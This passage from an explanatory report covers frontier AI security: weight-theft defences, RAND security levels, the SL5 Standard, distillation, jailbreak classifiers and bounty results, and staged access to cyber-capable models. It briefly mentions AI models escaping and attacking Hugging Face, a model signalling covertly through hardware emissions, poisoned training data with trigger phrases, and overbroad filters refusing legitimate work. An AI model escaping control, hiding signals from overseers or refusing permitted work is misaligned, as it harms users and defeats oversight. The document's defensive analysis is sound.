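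A developer can test these defences by red-teaming, which means hiring skilled hackers to try to steal the weights. At SL3, RAND wants the hired team to have substantial funding, the source code and an employee's credentials, so that it can act as an insider as well as an outsider. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence, each of which should protect the weights even if the other fails completely. The team tests each layer separately, and a failure of either counts as a failure of the whole system. This rule is demanding because attackers at this level may know of unreported software flaws, and one such flaw could disable an entire layer.

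### How long a theft takes

Limiting the speed of outgoing data helps protect model weights because they are so large. A terabyte of weights would take a long time to transfer at a low speed, whereas documents and passwords can be sent in seconds at almost any speed.

Without a limit on outbound data, someone could quickly copy out the hypothetical developer's model. A 10-gigabit link carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so one terabyte takes about 13 minutes. An engineer on call might need that long just to understand the alert.

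The developer therefore caps the total traffic leaving its servers. It can't set the cap below 4 megabytes a second, because its customers' answers take up that much. At that rate, stealing one terabyte takes about 2.9 days, some 300 times as long as without the cap. This gives the developer time to detect the theft and stop it, but a thief whom nobody notices still gets the whole file.

A thief who used the whole allowance would leave none for customers, and the developer would presumably notice. Using only a tenth of it, the theft would take 29 days. But the allowance has to be large enough for the busiest hour of the day, so at quieter times a thief can use the spare capacity without slowing anyone down.

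The thief may also not need the whole terabyte. RAND advises developers to assume that an attacker will copy only four bits of each weight, because models still work decently at that precision. The hypothetical model uses eight bits per weight, so this halves the file. Many models also contain smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. To allow for undiscovered tricks, it recommends treating the weights as at most a tenth of their actual size.

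A thief can shorten the theft further by copying from several sites at once. If the developer runs the model in five data centres and caps each at 4 megabytes a second, a thief with access to all five can take a different fifth of the file from each.

| What the thief takes | Size | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1 TB | 2.9 days | 14 hours |
| Every weight, at four bits | 500 GB | 35 hours | 6.9 hours |
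| A quarter of the weights, at four bits | 125 GB | 8.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| A tenth of the file, RAND's cautious assumption | 100 GB | 6.9 hours | 1.4 hours |

The figure of 2.9 days is therefore much too optimistic for planning. On RAND's assumption, a theft from one site that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would be over before 1 a.m. The developer needs either an automatic cut-off or someone on duty all night with the authority to shut down the service. It should also cap the total across all its sites, so that a thief gains nothing by spreading the theft among them.

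The developer can do better by treating different kinds of traffic separately. Customers need only text, so the developer can allow only text through their connection and cap all other traffic far more tightly. RAND's example limit for a researcher's server is 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, even a tenth of the file would take more than 28 years to copy. The thief would then have to disguise the weights as answers to customers, while the developer's monitors looked for unreadable output, very long connections and sudden increases in traffic. This separation fails if the thief controls the software that enforces it, so at SL4 RAND wants hardware to limit all continuous traffic out of the protected area.

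RAND's illustrative numbers don't fit together well. It suggests limiting the output of such a server to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, or 10 gigabytes for this model. It also suggests that each researcher might have a quota of one gigabyte a month, which with perhaps 50 accounts adds up to 600 gigabytes a year. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take a tenth of the file, but a hacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. It is safer to fix the yearly total first and then divide it into quotas.

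The experts disagreed sharply about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The arithmetic suggests that who is right depends on the connection. A limit can be very strong on a connection used by a few researchers who need little data, but it is weak on one that serves millions of customers who need a lot.

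### What developers say they have reached

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the company's security under those standards at the time in some detail, and also covers the safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic had added more than 100 controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Company computers would run only approved software. Anthropic had also begun to limit outgoing data, but it called these limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough only over time. It counted 5.2% of its employees as working on security or related tasks, just inside the 5–10% it had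 expected to need. It listed reducing the exceptions to its controls, and the ways around them, as work still to do.

The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some insiders and untargeted attacks by states. It left out states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It also left out what Anthropic called sophisticated insiders, defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. That definition could include an ordinary engineer with a grudge as well as a trained spy.

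Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it activated the standard, by changing a footnote in its policy. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it took the employees best placed to steal the weights out of the standard's scope. Controls on insiders remained, and two-party approval in particular would hinder them, but the company no longer had to show that these controls were good enough to stop such employees. RAND's SL3 includes disgruntled employees without any such exception, so ASL-3 security was a narrower claim than SL3 despite the shared number.

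ASL-3 is also no longer a good guide to Anthropic's position. Since its February 2026 rewrite, the company has set out its plans in Frontier Safety Roadmaps and its assessment of the danger in Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models. The latest Risk Report is therefore a better source than the 2025 standard for learning which thieves Anthropic now expects to stop.

OpenAI's thresholds, including the Critical one that GPT-6 Astra has crossed, describe obligations. An outsider can't tell from them which of RAND's security levels OpenAI has reached, or whether OpenAI counts its own engineers among the possible thieves. The same is true of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels.

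Thiergart pointed out in May 2025 that companies did not publish their security levels, so she offered her own estimate. She thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She didn't say which company was where, so we can't use her estimate to place OpenAI or Google DeepMind on the scale, and it is now well over a year old. She also mentioned that an engineer had left Google, which many regard as a leader in security, with more than 500 documents about chip design. These were documents rather than weights, and a limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed the engineer down. The case shows that even a company with a large security staff can fail to stop an employee.

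To compare developers fairly, an outsider would need to know which attackers each one expects to stop, which employees its security claim excludes, and when it last tested that claim.

### Signs that a programme exists only on paper

The clearest warning sign is that a developer can't say how many copies of the weights exist, where they are and who currently has access to them. Nearly every other control depends on an inventory of this kind. Two-party approval, for example, can't protect a copy that the developer doesn't know about.

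Exceptions can also weaken a security policy. Every large company grants some, and Anthropic was right to admit to its own. But when exceptions have no owner and no end date, or when staff routinely use an emergency override to skip the second approval, the policy no longer describes how the company works. An outsider can ask how many exceptions are open, how old the oldest one is and how often people used the override last month.

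A security programme is also weak if it depends on people remembering the rules. RAND cites the millions of emails meant for US military addresses, which end in .mil, that went to Mali's .ml addresses instead. Training cannot eliminate typing errors, but software can block the misaddressed messages. Similarly, a handbook rule against copying weights to a laptop relies on staff choosing to follow it unless the server also blocks the copying.

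General security certificates give limited reassurance. Anthropic holds several, including ISO 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security. A company can have orderly security management and still leave a way for someone to take out a terabyte of data. An attack exercise is better evidence, provided the testers may target the weights and start with an employee's credentials. A series of exercises that never finds anything should worry the reader more than one that does. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the design of its ASL-3 controls, which is the kind of result one would hope for from a serious audit.

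Protecting model weights also depends on whether security takes priority when it conflicts with a product deadline. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, and it counts leadership among the foundations of compliance. If the security team has never delayed a launch or refused a senior researcher access, it may lack the power to do so.

The limit on outgoing data is easy to test directly. The developer can create a harmless file as large as the weights, have someone try to send it out without warning the staff on duty, and measure how much leaves before anyone stops it. For the invented developer, that amount should be well under 100 gigabytes.

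## Securing weights and research secrets against states

A leading intelligence service could defeat the SL3 controls even if a developer implemented them all well. RAND's class for criminal syndicates describes operations by about ten experienced people who spend several months and up to $1 million. Its top class, OC5, describes operations by about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion. A state can also intercept communications in the telecoms network and give its agents legal cover.

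### What a state can do that a criminal group can't

Installing updates promptly protects a developer against software flaws that have been reported, but not against zero-days, which are flaws that only the attacker knows. A criminal group may have one zero-day, but a state can collect several and use them together, so it might get through both independent layers that RAND asks for at SL3. The developer's best response is to run less software, which leaves fewer flaws to find, and to add limits that still hold after the software has failed.

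A state can also tamper with hardware before the developer receives it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes a small processor on each server's motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system and can change the server's most basic software. Malicious code at that level can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government map the supply chains for AI data centres and discourage developers from buying the components in China.

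Two-party approval works only if a thief can't get two employees to cooperate. A state has the time and money to bribe, blackmail or seduce several people, or to have its own agent apply for a job.

An attacker with physical access may not need to break into the software. Computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with what they are computing. A state with equipment nearby may be able to recover information from either.

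### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* what a developer would need to start early to withstand such an attacker. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, contains 43 controls in ten families of the NIST catalogue that RAND also used for SL3. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, but their help doesn't commit either company to following the standard.

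The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. It leaves most of the ordinary controls of a high-security system to later versions, so a developer that implemented all 43 measures would still be well short of SL5.

| What takes years | What the Standard asks for | Why it has to start early |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Sealed, shielded rooms, normally windowless, with double-door entrances and no wireless devices | Shielding belongs in the walls, floor and ceiling, and is hard to add afterwards |
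| Hardware | AI chips that hide their memory from the host computer, run only signed code and encrypt what they send each other | Chipmakers have to design these features in before they manufacture the chip |
| Workforce | Five levels of vetting and monitoring, with two people from the top level present in the secure rooms | The company has to build a vetting programme and may need new legal powers or government help |

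The building rules adapt those for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Racks that process the protected weights need an additional 100 decibels of shielding, which reduces the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. The extra shielding is required partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

About a third of the controls concern buying equipment and checking suppliers. Current chips don't meet the requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's main processor to isolate their memory, and the threat models of commercial chips exclude physical attacks. An attacker could also leak the weights through a series of authorised operations, so checking that every program is authorised isn't enough. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could accept only approved sequences, or that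 developers could combine many small operations into larger ones and verify those.

The staffing measures may be the weakest part. A company can ask employees to fill in a form like the US government's security questionnaire, but it can check the answers only against sources it can legally access. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring, and the Standard does not yet specify how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent level. The Standard also expresses doubt that private vetting can be good enough. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to work on personnel as well as hardware, software and facilities.

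#### A network inside a network

The Standard is mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. Such a developer would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could cut the model off from the internet.

Researchers would work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be in enclaves within that network, each in a single building. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave, and nobody could write code there interactively. Researchers and AI agents would run their experiments outside the enclaves. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave, even if an attacker controlled all the software.

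Such a cap is very restrictive. RAND advises developers to plan for the theft of a tenth of a model's file, which for the invented developer is 100 gigabytes. If it wants copying that much to take at least a year, it must cap output at about 3.2 kilobytes per second, or roughly 800 tokens per second. Its public service sends out a million tokens per second, so the enclave could supply less than a thousandth of that. The Standard acknowledges that its cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output people need. A developer could reduce the output by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by having the protected model send out only research plans for weaker models to carry out.

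Training across several sites would be harder still. Enclaves in different buildings may not connect directly, so any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Each site could train alone and exchange updates once a day. If a training step took ten seconds, a site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges. Nobody has shown that frontier training would work this way. As an alternative, the Standard raises the possibility that several encryption devices in series could make a long-distance link safe enough.

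Training data could also carry an attack into the network, for example if someone planted text online that trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. The Standard requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, but says that no available screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

### Why running a finished model is easier

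RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) addresses the smaller problem of running a trained model. It proposes facilities built to SL5 for this purpose alone and argues that developers could build them today with proven technology.

The design divides the system into separate parts, so that breaking into one doesn't give an attacker control of the others. It connects parts with data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. For example, an optical fibre might have a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, and no software flaw can make the sensor transmit. A model that answers questions has to receive the questions and send out the answers, so diodes can't seal it completely, and the developer would still need to limit the output.

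Engineers have formally verified the protocols for passing data between the parts, which means they have proved mathematically that the protocols meet their specifications. Such proofs are practical for small components that do one job but very difficult for large, general-purpose software, so the design keeps features to a minimum. A proof also covers only what is in the specification, so it wouldn't reveal that someone had altered the chip that runs the verified component.

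Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices using a safety-engineering method that starts from the losses to prevent rather than a list of threats. Their data centre would have fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and hardly any staff on site. It would run intermittently, and its users would have to tolerate delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefit.

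Development needs almost everything these designs remove. Researchers change their code constantly, while a finished model can run the same software for months, needing only questions, electricity and occasional maintenance. Training takes in huge amounts of outside data, any of which could be poisoned. It may also need more computing power than one site can supply, and it involves many people who have to look inside the model.

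This makes the inference design easier to achieve but limits what it protects. The weights have to exist at the training site before anyone can move them to the secure site, and a state that stole them from the training site would have no reason to attack the secure one. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that their restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. They would make most sense for a model trained under comparable protection.

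### What data-centre standards still leave out

NIST's draft SP 800-239, published in July 2026, compares AI data centres with supercomputers, for which the agency already has security guidance. Its most useful addition is a list of weaknesses in the computing equipment. For instance, if a chip's memory isn't properly cleared between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. Attackers can also corrupt a model by disturbing the memory that stores it. The draft recommends extensive logging, hardware that verifies software before running it, confidential computing, and human approval for critical actions such as putting a new model into service.

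Guo and Tomlinson restrict the draft to the computing environment. They describe supply-chain and insider threats but leave the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to related work. The SL5 Standard largely starts with those areas, so the two documents complement each other. Guo and Tomlinson don't say which class of attacker their recommendations should stop, and a data centre could follow them all and still be unable to claim any of RAND's security levels.

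NIST's draft concludes that there are no established standards yet specifically for AI data centres. General standards may suit these sites badly because, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the sites contain an unprecedented concentration of valuable assets and face both capable states and sophisticated insiders. Public comments on the draft closed on 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, suggests that the result may become part of federal purchasing requirements, which would give it more force than a voluntary guide usually has.

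### Research secrets

Even if a developer secured its weights perfectly, a state could still steal the knowledge of how to make them. At the enclave's limit of 3.2 kilobytes a second, copying a tenth of the hypothetical model would take a year, but copying a 7,500-word description of how the developer trained it would take about 13 seconds. An employee could also remember the main points.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge algorithmic insights, which include model designs and ways to prepare data, improve a trained model and run it more cheaply. Their report cites research showing that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but can use a stolen method to improve every model they train afterwards. The method is worth much less to someone without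 the chips, data and engineers to use it, so well-resourced states are the most worrying thieves.

With the help of 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal research insights. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, including watching a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and learning it from a former employee. The experts thought even amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, usually by exploiting a developer's mistake such as an exposed password, so preparing for a state starts with basic security.

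The report defines five insight security levels, each matched to one of RAND's classes of attacker. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of secrets, a programme against insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. The fourth and fifth could require isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on remote work, travel and what researchers may discuss.

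The main principle at every level is compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the secrets they need for their work. A spy who recruited one researcher would then get only part of the recipe. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, which is harder when they can't discuss those ideas. AI tools can also weaken compartmentalisation, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one team's secret while helping another.

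A developer may reasonably choose a lower security level for its insights than for its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that choice to each organisation, because it depends on how valuable and how dangerous each insight is. However, a state that can't get the weights may go after the insights instead.

### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, someone sends a model a large number of questions, records the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when an outsider does it without permission. The copy will have different weights and may be worse in many respects, but it will also lack the original developer's filters and monitoring.

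Guo and Tomlinson describe large-scale automated querying aimed at cloning specialised models and cite cases that Anthropic flagged. They recommend logging questions and answers to detect such querying, and using AI systems to assess each prompt before the model responds.

Detection is difficult because each question can look legitimate. Suppose a rival wants a billion tokens of answers from the invented developer and spreads the work over 1,000 accounts for 30 days. Each account would receive about 33,000 tokens a day, or 25,000 words, which is plausible for a busy programmer. All 1,000 together would make up less than 0.04% of the developer's traffic. The developer would have to notice that the accounts were related, perhaps because they paid in the same way or asked suspiciously similar questions.

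The SL5 Standard counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect. Cutting off public access to the model keeps outsiders from using its outputs to train an imitation, but a developer that sells access doesn't have that option. It can withhold the model's written reasoning, which gives an imitator less to learn from, but it still has to give customers useful answers.

### Whether anyone can keep a leading state out

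Some of RAND's experts doubted that any defence would hold against a leading state, and RAND's definition of SL5 allows for that doubt. RAND describes SL3 as a system that can "likely" stop its attackers, but SL5 only as one that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. RAND's inference facility is also still a proposal. Its materials may be proven, but RAND recommends that others now begin detailed design and prototyping, so there is no record of how well the whole system resists an attack.

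Partial security can still be valuable, because states have limited resources. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, each with 100 people and $10 million, but only a handful of OC5 operations. If a developer can defeat OC4 operations, a state has to decide whether the developer's model is worth using one of its few OC5 operations. This argument is weakest for the kind of developer the SL5 Standard is written for. A model that could automate AI research might well be a state's top target, and the state might then spend more on stealing it than RAND's scale allows for.

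"State-proof" can usefully be treated as a probability over time. Suppose a developer has an 85% chance of keeping its weights safe from a determined state for two years. That would be a major improvement on near-certain theft. But if four developers had equally capable models and each independently had an 85% chance, the chance that all four kept their weights safe would be only 52%. A state that needs only one of these models can choose the easiest target, so one developer's investment in security achieves much less if its closest competitors don't match it.

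### The cost to research

The SL5 Standard would require researchers who study a protected model's internals to have their code tested and signed before running it. They couldn't try an idea, look at the result and change a line, as programmers normally do. This would slow some safety research too, since studying a model's internals is one way to find out whether it can be trusted.

Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the burden of the enclaves by keeping most work outside them. Researchers could experiment quickly there, even with code that no human had fully reviewed, provided they ran it in confined environments. They could test many ideas on smaller models first. The plan also lets developers prepare the buildings and hardware now and accept the daily restrictions only when a model requires them.

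No developer has reported running its research this way, so the size of the slowdown is unknown. A developer could estimate it with a small trial. One research team would work under the enclave rules for a month while another did similar work under the usual rules, and the developer would compare how many experiments each completed.

### How much time secrecy buys

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. If anyone will soon be able to download a model with a dangerous capability, spending years securing that capability may seem pointless.

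The historical rate of progress in methods partly supports this objection. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rival that is four months behind needs about 1.4 times as much, which a rich state could buy. But the eight-month figure is an average, and a single breakthrough may save far more computing power than four months of ordinary progress.

An estimate based on models that outsiders can test also leaves out models that developers hold back. If developers stopped releasing their strongest models, rivals could no longer distil them, and the gap might grow. The gap for a particular dangerous capability could also differ from the overall gap, since a model may be close to the frontier in mathematics but well behind it in cyberattacks.

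Four months can still help if people use the time well. A developer with a strong cyber model could give defenders access first, so they could repair critical software before attackers had similar help. Security also protects against sabotage. A state that could alter a developer's model might plant a hidden behaviour in it, and a good open-weight alternative would not protect customers who relied on the altered model.

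The short lead weakens the case for building a highly secure facility to protect one model. A facility that takes three years to build will open long after today's models have lost their advantage. It has to be built to protect the models the developer trains next, and the case for it depends on expecting those models to be much more dangerous than current ones.

### Promising SL5

A developer that wants to commit to SL5 could promise to implement a list of controls, but it could keep that promise and still lose the weights through a route the list didn't cover. Version 0.1 of the Standard is also too incomplete to serve as the list. If the developer instead promises that no state will steal the weights, it can't show that it has succeeded, because the best operations may never be discovered.

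Such a promise is also hard to keep. It depends on chipmakers adding the right features and perhaps on a government agreeing to vet staff, neither of which the developer controls. The burden starts years before the danger is certain, and competitors that make no promise don't bear it. This kind of competition was part of the reason Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

A developer could more credibly promise to complete early steps by set dates, such as signing a contract for chips with the required features, finishing one shielded building, and having enough vetted staff to run it around the clock. Outsiders can check each step, and a missed date would show that the developer was falling behind while there was still time to respond.

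## Limiting what users can do with a released model

Information security protects a model's weights from outsiders, but customers who buy access can still use the model, and a few may want help with an attack. The developer uses several layers of protection against this. It decides who may have an account, trains the model to refuse some requests, and runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. It later reviews each account's activity and responds to any abuse it finds.

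### Accounts and refusals

Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts under invented names or to return after a ban. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic asks for a government ID and a live selfie before it unlocks certain features. Such checks take little computing power, but they turn away legitimate users who lack the required documents or don't want to share them. They also can't detect bad intentions in someone with a clean record. A developer can measure how well the checks work by paying testers to open accounts under false identities and recording how often they succeed.

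The model itself can refuse harmful requests. This stops people who ask openly, and it takes almost no extra computation. It works much less well against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around the safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model protected only by its own training refused just 14% of jailbreak attempts. A developer also has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

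### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built classifiers to catch harmful exchanges that the model itself fails to refuse. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. Under its rules on chemical weapons, for example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help someone purify restricted chemicals. Another model then wrote many example requests and answers for each rule, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them. One classifier read the user's request. The other scored the answer as the model wrote it and cut it off if the score passed a limit.

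The main target was the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. A jailbreak that gets only one answer is of little use, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. The better-known percentages describe this later version, not the prototype that people attacked. *Anthropic's Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

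Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system around a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look innocent without the question. Using it on all traffic would have taken 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers, so they put a check that needs much less computation, called a probe, in front of it. The probe applies a simple formula to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. For one model of 27 billion parameters, they estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Only exchanges with a high probe score, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to the full classifier. For these, the system decides by a weighted average of the two scores.

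To test the result, Cunningham and colleagues gave attackers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The attackers found one such vulnerability after 30 hours, and no method produced answers to all eight questions.

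| | Prototype, 2025 | Practical version, 2025 | Production system, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testing | Over 3,000 hours | Automated tests | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts |
| Strength | No universal jailbreak found | Over 95% of test attacks refused | One high-risk vulnerability found |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | High | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of requests |
| Added computing | Not the focus of the test | 23.7% | About 1% |

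The 2026 evaluation measures how rarely people find a method that works, rather than the share of attacks blocked. This measure is probably the better guide to a determined attacker, who keeps changing methods until one succeeds. The closest figure to the share blocked comes from a separate test on about 7,000 stored exchanges, in which a probe alone let through roughly 1.4% of attacks.

One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is also weaker evidence of progress than it may appear. Attackers found 13 in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and if attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The results support a claim that the system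 is hard to break, but not that it is unbreakable.

The saving in computing is much clearer. The improvement in refusals is real but smaller than the table suggests, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of it. A refusal rate of 0.05% can still matter. If each of the invented developer's ten million daily tasks took 20 requests, its classifiers would refuse 100,000 requests a day. If those refusals fell at random, about 1% of tasks would have at least one request refused.

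### The cost of a broad filter

These low refusal rates apply to classifiers that cover a narrow subject. The developer of a more capable model may want to block a much wider area, where most requests are legitimate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The system passed them to a less capable model, so users got a weaker answer rather than none. Holding back the whole model until the filter was more precise would have delayed it by weeks or months for everyone else.

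It then spent several weeks rewriting the rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. By August 2026 these changes had reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to the weaker model, so the stronger model wasn't yet usable for professional drug development.

Cybersecurity has the same problem. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude for interesting patterns in the new configuration options of git, a common programming tool, and getting a notice that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Such blocks are annoying, but users who see one know to look elsewhere. Anthropic initially hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which concerned the development of frontier AI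 models. Fortune (2026) reports that after complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, while warning of more false positives. Hiding a safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, but honest users then cannot tell whether a poor answer is deliberate.

### Reviewing use and responding to abuse

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a plan that only becomes visible over weeks. A developer has to keep records and compare them to find such a plan. Anthropic therefore requires data retention from members of its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the cyber filters for security professionals. The main drawback is reduced privacy, and some customers have confidentiality duties that make retention difficult.

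People can't read everything the classifiers flag. The hypothetical developer would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each of its 100,000 blocked requests. It could instead look for accounts with repeated flags. An innocent account that sends 1,000 requests a month would collect five or more flags by chance only about once in 6,000 months. However, some innocent customers do work that is flagged repeatedly. A vaccine researcher may collect dozens of flags and would appear near the top of the list next to any real attacker. The account checks also help here, because reviewers who know who the customer is can more easily tell the two apart.

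The developer can test its review by having staff imitate abusive customers over several weeks. It can then measure how many of these accounts the reviewers find and how much the accounts obtain before they are found.

When reviewers find abuse, they can close the account at once, but a new jailbreak may already have spread to other people. The developer then has to write new training examples, retrain the classifier and check that it hasn't started to block legitimate work. The time from the first report to a working fix is a good measure of how well this layer works. In an emergency the developer can broaden the filter or withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic paused Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone after the White House ordered it to bar foreign nationals from both models, although misuse by a customer wasn't the stated reason. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model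 Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration of security companies that had come to depend on the models. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic prepared to restore access to Fable 5, according to DIGIT (2026).

### Staged access

A developer can also give a dangerous capability to a few chosen users first and widen the group later. People outside the group can't reach the model to jailbreak it, so this protects against misuse even when the filters are weak.

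Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing (2026)*, dated 7 April, the company announced that it would not make the model generally available. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others would use it to repair important software. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, one of them 27 years old. Mozilla used the model to help fix 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World (2026). By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

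Anthropic then added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. It acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for general release and that, as far as it knew, no one else had either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public anyway, with a broad filter. One of its product heads told Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), that the filter would also divert some legitimate security work. Anthropic had apparently compensated for the filter's imprecision by blocking more.

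OpenAI also restricted the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. The version it released to the public in September 2026 refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received access to the full cyber capabilities. This protection is weaker than it was for Mythos Preview, because outsiders could not use that model at all. The public can send requests to Astra, and only refusals and filters prevent users from exploiting whatever cyber ability the public version retains. The benefit is that many more people can use the model for everything else.

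#### Who gains and who loses

The gain to defenders extends well beyond the selected partners. For example, everyone who uses Firefox benefits when Mozilla repairs it. But a hospital with a badly configured network gets little from repairs to shared software, and it can't examine that network with a model it isn't allowed to use. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In June, just over 200 had access to Mythos Preview, so a private company was in effect deciding who could defend themselves best. Axios reports that others had spent two months lobbying for access.

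When OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face couldn't use the leading US models to defend itself because their safeguards did not distinguish defender from attacker. It turned instead to a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues*.

The restriction in April still seems justified. On the day of the announcement, the independent developer Willison (2026) took that view in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. An immediate public release would have given attackers the model before anyone had repaired the flaws it finds. The case weakens with time, though. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and it said the bottleneck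 had moved from finding flaws to verifying and repairing them. The restriction will achieve little if the flaws aren't repaired before those models arrive.

A fair scheme needs a way for people the developer didn't think of to request access. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for. A faster route would also help companies under attack, which can't wait for an ordinary application to be processed.

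### Why open weights remove most of these layers

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these layers, as theft does, because the copies run outside the developer's control. The developer has no accounts to check or review. It can publish classifiers with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off.

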